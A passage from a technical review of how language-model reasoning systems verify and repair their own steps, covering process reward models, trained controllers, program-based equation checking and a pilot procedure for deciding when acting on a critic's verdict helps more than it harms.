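Even so, the model learned coding two to three times as fast as it did with random restarts or GRPO. The method scored highest on seven of ten reasoning benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and on six with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The pattern of gains is puzzling, though, and leaves it unclear how much the method improved mathematical reasoning. On new problems from the olympiad collection used for training, Qwen scored 26.0% before training and 25.5% after. Its largest gain was in physics, from 26.6% to 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs.

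The finished model answers without restarting or checking. This training is meant to reduce the error rate $e$ in the earlier probability model. It may not reduce the false-acceptance rate $a$, which needs to be measured again after training.

### Step scorers trained from final answers

A process reward model can replace self-evaluation at run time or supply rewards during training. Math-Shepherd, which supplied the rewards for training RLoT's controller, was itself trained on estimates of whether continuations from each step would reach the correct answer. Its scores therefore reflect whether the correct answer is still reachable after a step more than whether the step itself is correct.

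Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a scorer from final answers without extra continuations. They assume that a solution is right only if every step is right. The scorer estimates the probability $p_t$ that each prefix contains an error. Training combines these estimates into one for the whole solution and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong.

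The obvious way to combine them is to take the highest $p_t$. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the scorer learned to judge only the complete solution, because the last prefix contains all the steps. They instead use a weighted average that gives every prefix some influence and suspicious ones more:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Suppose an error in the third of four steps gives estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The plain average is 0.50. The weighted average is 0.65 with $\alpha=1$ and 0.89 with $\alpha=0.2$, close to the maximum of 0.9.

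With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for the same model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. It scored 65.7 on the grade-school problems but only 19.9 on the hardest set. Sun and colleagues report a much higher average, 84.4, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in thinking mode, so a small trained scorer isn't necessarily better than a strong general model.

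The scorer was more useful for choosing among complete solutions by weak generators. Given 64 solutions per problem from Mistral-7B, it chose a correct one for 35.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 22.8% for a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that right answers reached through faulty reasoning break their assumption, and that scorers trained on human step labels still do better. In another experiment, they combined human step labels into one label per solution, and a scorer trained on the combined labels nearly matched one trained on the individual labels. Much of the disadvantage may therefore come from using the final answer to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

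### Training the controller

Training can also adapt a controller's choices to how reliable its scores usually are.

Hao and colleagues compared several ways to choose actions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, GPQA and StrategyQA.

| How the system chooses actions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No controller (direct answers) | 63.89% |
| "Refine" repeatedly | 64.14% |
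| "Debate" repeatedly | 65.03% |
| Fixed order: decompose, reason, refine | 65.22% |
| Supervised training | 65.66% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewards from a final-answer model | 69.14% |
| Reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd rewards with added noise | 70.68% |
| Reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd rewards | 72.18% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewards from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.82% |

For supervised training, the researchers collected 20,000 examples of random actions and their scores, trained a model to predict each action's score, and then always took the action with the highest prediction. Hao and colleagues attribute the weaker result of supervised training to the random data, since reinforcement learning can concentrate on sequences of actions that work. Reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, so it can favour an action whose reward comes only after another step.

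Better reward models gave better controllers, but even rewards from a model that scores only final answers improved on direct answering by more than five points. Math-Shepherd's scores correlated only weakly with a correct final answer, at 0.19 to 0.22 on average. Such a score is unreliable for any one step, but training averages over thousands of steps. Averaging also removes much of the random noise that Hao and colleagues added, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as a reward model's tendency to give high scores to plausible but wrong algebra.

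A controller doesn't seem to need training on the model it will control. On the MATH benchmark, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 53.60% with a controller trained on its own reasoning, 56.56% with one trained on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 56.94% with one trained on GPT-4o-mini. The controllers probably learned general habits, such as refining after a calculation, more than any one model's blind spots. Training a controller takes only about 19 million tokens, but a team that already has a working one may gain more by improving the verdicts it receives.

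## Outside checks and rules for acting on a verdict

A program that checks a step doesn't share the generator's blind spots, so its verdict should replace the model's wherever such a check is possible. Much reasoning contains steps that no program can check, and for those an engineer has to decide whether acting on an unreliable verdict will do more good than harm. That depends on how accurate the verdict is, how often the system fails without intervention, and how often a repair breaks correct work. In one experiment, a critic that predicted failures well still lowered an agent's performance by about 26 percentage points.

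### What a reliable verifier adds

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared self-evaluation with checking by a program. GPT-4 tried 100 problems each from the Game of 24, graph colouring (colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match) and two planning tasks, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the names of the moves. Either GPT-4 or a program judged each answer, and GPT-4 tried again after a rejection, for up to 15 rounds.

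| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 judges its own answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| A program reports only right or wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| A program names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, until a program accepts one | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Majority vote over 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

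Self-evaluation lowered accuracy in every task except Blocksworld, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In graph colouring, it accepted only 25 of 382 wrong answers, but it also rejected 113 of 118 right ones. The loop discarded nearly every good colouring and often ended with a worse one. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 19% of invalid plans and rejected 15% of valid ones.

Most of the improvement came from having a reliable verifier rather than from the feedback. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, asking the same question again without mentioning the failed attempts worked about as well as explaining the error. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%.

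These tasks have complete formal rules, so a program can check a whole answer, whereas it can usually check only some lines of ordinary mathematical reasoning.

### Checking equations as the model writes them

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check individual equations while the model is still writing its solution.

1. A text-matching program picks out each equation as soon as it is complete, and splits a chain such as $a=b=c$ into two equations.
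2. Filters remove definitions, trivial statements and equations whose two sides contain different symbols. Many equations of the last kind state a condition to solve, so they aren't meant to hold for all values.
3. SymPy, a computer algebra program, calculates both sides. If the equation contains symbols, SymPy tries several values for them.
4. If the two sides disagree, the system deletes anything the model wrote after that step. It then adds a message that begins with "Wait", identifies the line above as wrong and gives the two values.
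5. The model continues from there. The system interrupts it at most three times per question.

If SymPy can't evaluate an equation or runs out of time, the system does nothing. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor while the model keeps writing, so the system discards only 1 to 16 tokens per answer on average.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts at each. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, and the models used 6% to 7% more tokens.

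| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain on answers with a detectable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

The last column shows that accuracy on the flagged answers rose by only 6 to 10 points, even though the message identified the exact line that was wrong. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's net gain came from problems that it solved in some of its other attempts but not all. The checks made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but added little on problems it never solved.

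The method can't detect a misread problem, a bad strategy or a false premise followed by valid algebra. In the Mark's garden problem, it would flag 10 × (1 + 0.8) = 17 but pass 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is correct arithmetic for the wrong quantity. It would also skip RLoT's wrong equation, $3q=24p-36$, because the two sides contain different symbols.

The checker can also raise false alarms. The equation $x^2=2x+3$ has the same symbol on both sides, so it would probably get through the filters. It is true only when $x$ is 3 or −1, so the numerical test would reject it even if the model correctly wrote it as a condition to solve. A team whose problems involve solving equations should count such cases before it lets the checker interrupt the model.

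In a system like RLoT, the program could supply the calculation score whenever it returns a verdict, but the model would still have to judge the modelling.

### The condition for a useful intervention

When the only verdict available is an unreliable one, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, offer a simple test of whether to act on it. Run the same tasks with and without the intervention, and let

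- $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without it,
- $r$ (recovery) be the share of those failures that succeed with it, and
- $d$ (disruption) be the share of the original successes that fail with it.

As in the earlier formula for revisions, the intervention gains $pr$ and loses $(1-p)d$. It therefore helps when $pr > (1-p)d$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, reach the same condition for a model that revises its own answers over several rounds. They recommend another round only when

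$$\frac{\text{ECR}}{\text{EIR}} > \frac{\text{Acc}}{1-\text{Acc}}$$

Here ECR is the error correction rate, EIR is the error introduction rate and Acc is the current accuracy. These correspond to $r$, $d$ and $1-p$, so the condition becomes $r/d > (1-p)/p$, or $pr > (1-p)d$ again. This condition also agrees with the earlier result that accuracy approaches $r/(r+d)$ over many rounds if the rates stay constant, because another round helps only while accuracy is below that limit.

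Vasudev and colleagues work through an example from ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The agent ran on Qwen-3-8B, and the critic was a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to predict whether a run would fail. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again ("rollback") or kept the action and added a warning.

In a pilot on 50 tasks, the agent failed about 89% of the time without the critic. Intervention recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, so under the rule it should help when the failure rate is above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. The agent's failure rate was higher than that. Out of 100 tasks, intervention would recover about 11 of the 89 failures and disrupt about 6 of the 11 successes.

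The prediction was right that success would rise, but it overestimated the gain. With a baseline of 5.8%, the pilot's rates implied a gain of about 8 points. In the full test on 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to between 6.9% and 8.6%, depending on the type of intervention.

The pilot was also less conclusive than its percentages suggest. The percentages are consistent with a total of 150 runs, in which the system recovered 16 failures and disrupted 9 of only 16 successes. If the intervention had no overall effect, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time.

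### How an accurate critic did damage

The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, so it usually ranked steps from failing runs above steps from successful ones. AUROC measures only this ranking, not how many successful runs the critic will interrupt at a given cut-off or what the agent will do after an interruption.

The next table gives rollback results on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The recovery rates, disruption rates and thresholds are calculated from the published success rates.

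| Agent's model | Critic's AUROC | Failures without the critic | Recovered | Disrupted | Threshold | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.98 | 43% | 18% | 18% | 49% | −2.3 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.97 | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% | −1.6 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.90 | 36% | 11% | 46% | 81% | −25.5 points |

All three agents failed less often than the thresholds above which intervention would help, so intervening made all of them worse. The critic was somewhat less accurate for MiniMax, but MiniMax differed most from the other two in how badly it responded to interruption.

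Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded almost immediately. A rollback that early often made the agent abandon a right answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions until the run reached its limit of three interventions.

Vasudev and colleagues tried six cut-offs for the critic with Qwen-3-8B, and all did worse than using no critic. The best gave 54% success, compared with 57% without one. Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53%. At the critic's usual cut-off, success was 51%, compared with 49% when the agent was interrupted at random equally often. More detailed warnings, in which the agent's own model explained what seemed wrong, raised success from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B but lowered it from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax.

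An agent may also recover without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes one that typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It identified the problem one step later and eventually returned to the airline's site to resume the search. Waiting gives an agent the chance to recover, but it takes time, and Bu and colleagues found that recovery becomes less likely the longer a run continues after its error.

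### Repairs are riskiest when most answers are right

A system with 75% accuracy has three right answers for every wrong one, so repair raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than three times the share of right answers it spoils. At 95% accuracy, the ratio must be more than 19. Reitich points out that at this level, a repair that spoils more than 1/19 (5.3%) of the right answers will lower accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

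Applying RLoT's "refine" action repeatedly lowered accuracy on a benchmark where the model had few errors to fix and raised average accuracy on two where it had more. When Hao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K was 87.72%, compared with 91.58% for direct answers, a difference of 51 correct answers out of 1,319. On GPQA and StrategyQA, where direct answers were right 31% and 69% of the time, repeated refinement gained an average of 2.3 points.

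More accurate models may gain even less from self-correction. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%. At the DeepSeek model's accuracy, changing just over 1% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel the benefit. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors, so a high detection rate doesn't guarantee a high correction rate.

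### How strict to make the trigger

The same inequality applies to a single verdict if $p$ is the chance that a rejected step is faulty. The earlier verifier accepts half of the faulty steps and rejects 5% of the correct ones. If a repair fixes 75% of faulty steps and damages 20% of correct ones, the threshold for $p$ is 0.2/(0.75 + 0.2), or 21%.

In the earlier calculation, 53% of rejected steps are faulty when 10% of all steps are faulty, so the controller should refine rejected steps. If only 2% of all steps are faulty, with the same verifier and repair, then 17% of rejected steps are faulty and refining a rejected step does more harm than good.

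Collecting several verdicts lets the engineer choose how readily the system acts. The next table uses the rejection rates for nine verdicts from *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* and assumes that a repair fixes 30% of wrong answers and makes 20% of right ones wrong.

| When the system tries a repair | Net gain per 100 answers if 50 are wrong | Net gain per 100 answers if 10 are wrong |
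|---|---|---|
| At least one of nine verdicts is a rejection | +7.3 | −9.6 |
| Most of the nine are rejections | +7.5 | −3.3 |
| All nine are rejections | +4.7 | +0.1 |

A majority of the nine verdicts is enough to justify acting on a rejection when many answers are wrong. When few are wrong, the gains from acting on even a unanimous rejection barely offset the losses, and collecting nine verdicts would not be worthwhile.

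### Running a pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before a team turns on any intervention. The procedure below combines that pilot with Reitich's advice on recording results.

1. **Choose tasks in the same mix as real use**, with answers that a person or program can check. In one of Reitich's experiments, rates pooled across difficulty levels predicted accuracy to within about one point when the mix stayed the same. They were wrong by an average of seven points when all the test problems came from one level.
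2. **Run every task with the repair action off and on**, and keep everything else the same. Then run the tasks with it off a second time, to see how many results change by chance.
3. **Record each task's result in both conditions.** Totals aren't enough. In one published test, self-correction reduced GPT-4's right answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. Reitich shows that it could have spoiled 8 and corrected none, or spoiled 17 and corrected all 9 of the wrong ones.
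4. **Calculate $p$, $r$ and $d$**, and turn the action on only if $p$ is clearly above $d/(r+d)$. Check the raw counts as well, because a high success rate leaves few failures from which to estimate $r$.
5. **Choose the trigger** by repeating the comparison with stricter and looser rules, then test the chosen rule on new tasks.
6. **Repeat the pilot after any change** to the model, the repair prompt or the information it contains. When Reitich added another model's notes to a prompt for revising code, the number of working programs that the revision broke rose from 28 to 100 out of 357.

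Fifty tasks are enough to reveal severe harm, since at MiniMax's rates the team would see about 15 disruptions and 2 recoveries. Detecting small effects takes far more data. Even 202 tasks with three runs each would reliably detect only a change of at least about four points.

### Limiting retries, and when to vote instead

Most of the benefit from repeated repair comes early. In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) had GPT-4 check and correct its answers to 440 reasoning problems. Accuracy was 73.4% with a limit of one round, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four. They had planted errors in 360 of the problems, which favours correction, so the best limit for ordinary work may be lower. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of program repair with models including GPT-5.1, found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. A third repair may therefore not be worth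 trying on a task where two have failed.

Two or three repairs per problem is a reasonable starting limit, with none in an agent's first two steps. Self-Step Rejection also sets a limit, and stops checking after 12 rejections. The system should save every version so that it can undo a bad repair. CyberCorrect returns to the previous version if the error score rises by more than 0.1, and removing this rule reduced accuracy from 79.8% to 77.1%. But the score depends partly on the model's own judgement, so it may not rise when a repair replaces a right answer with a convincing wrong one.

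If the pilot finds more disruptions than recoveries, the team should use the extra computation to run the task again from the start, which leaves the original answer intact. On HotPotQA, a perfect critic would have raised success by 4.0 to 7.7 points by intervening only in runs that were going to fail. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have raised it by 6.7 to 11.0 points. No real system always chooses the better result, so the actual gain depends on how the system chooses.

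If a program can check the final answer, the system should keep sampling answers until one passes. Otherwise it can take a majority vote, but only if right answers are common enough to win. In Stechly and colleagues' four tasks, the accuracy of voting over 15 answers was within two points of that of a single attempt. If the same wrong answer keeps winning, the model needs new information, such as a calculation by a program or a critique from a different model.
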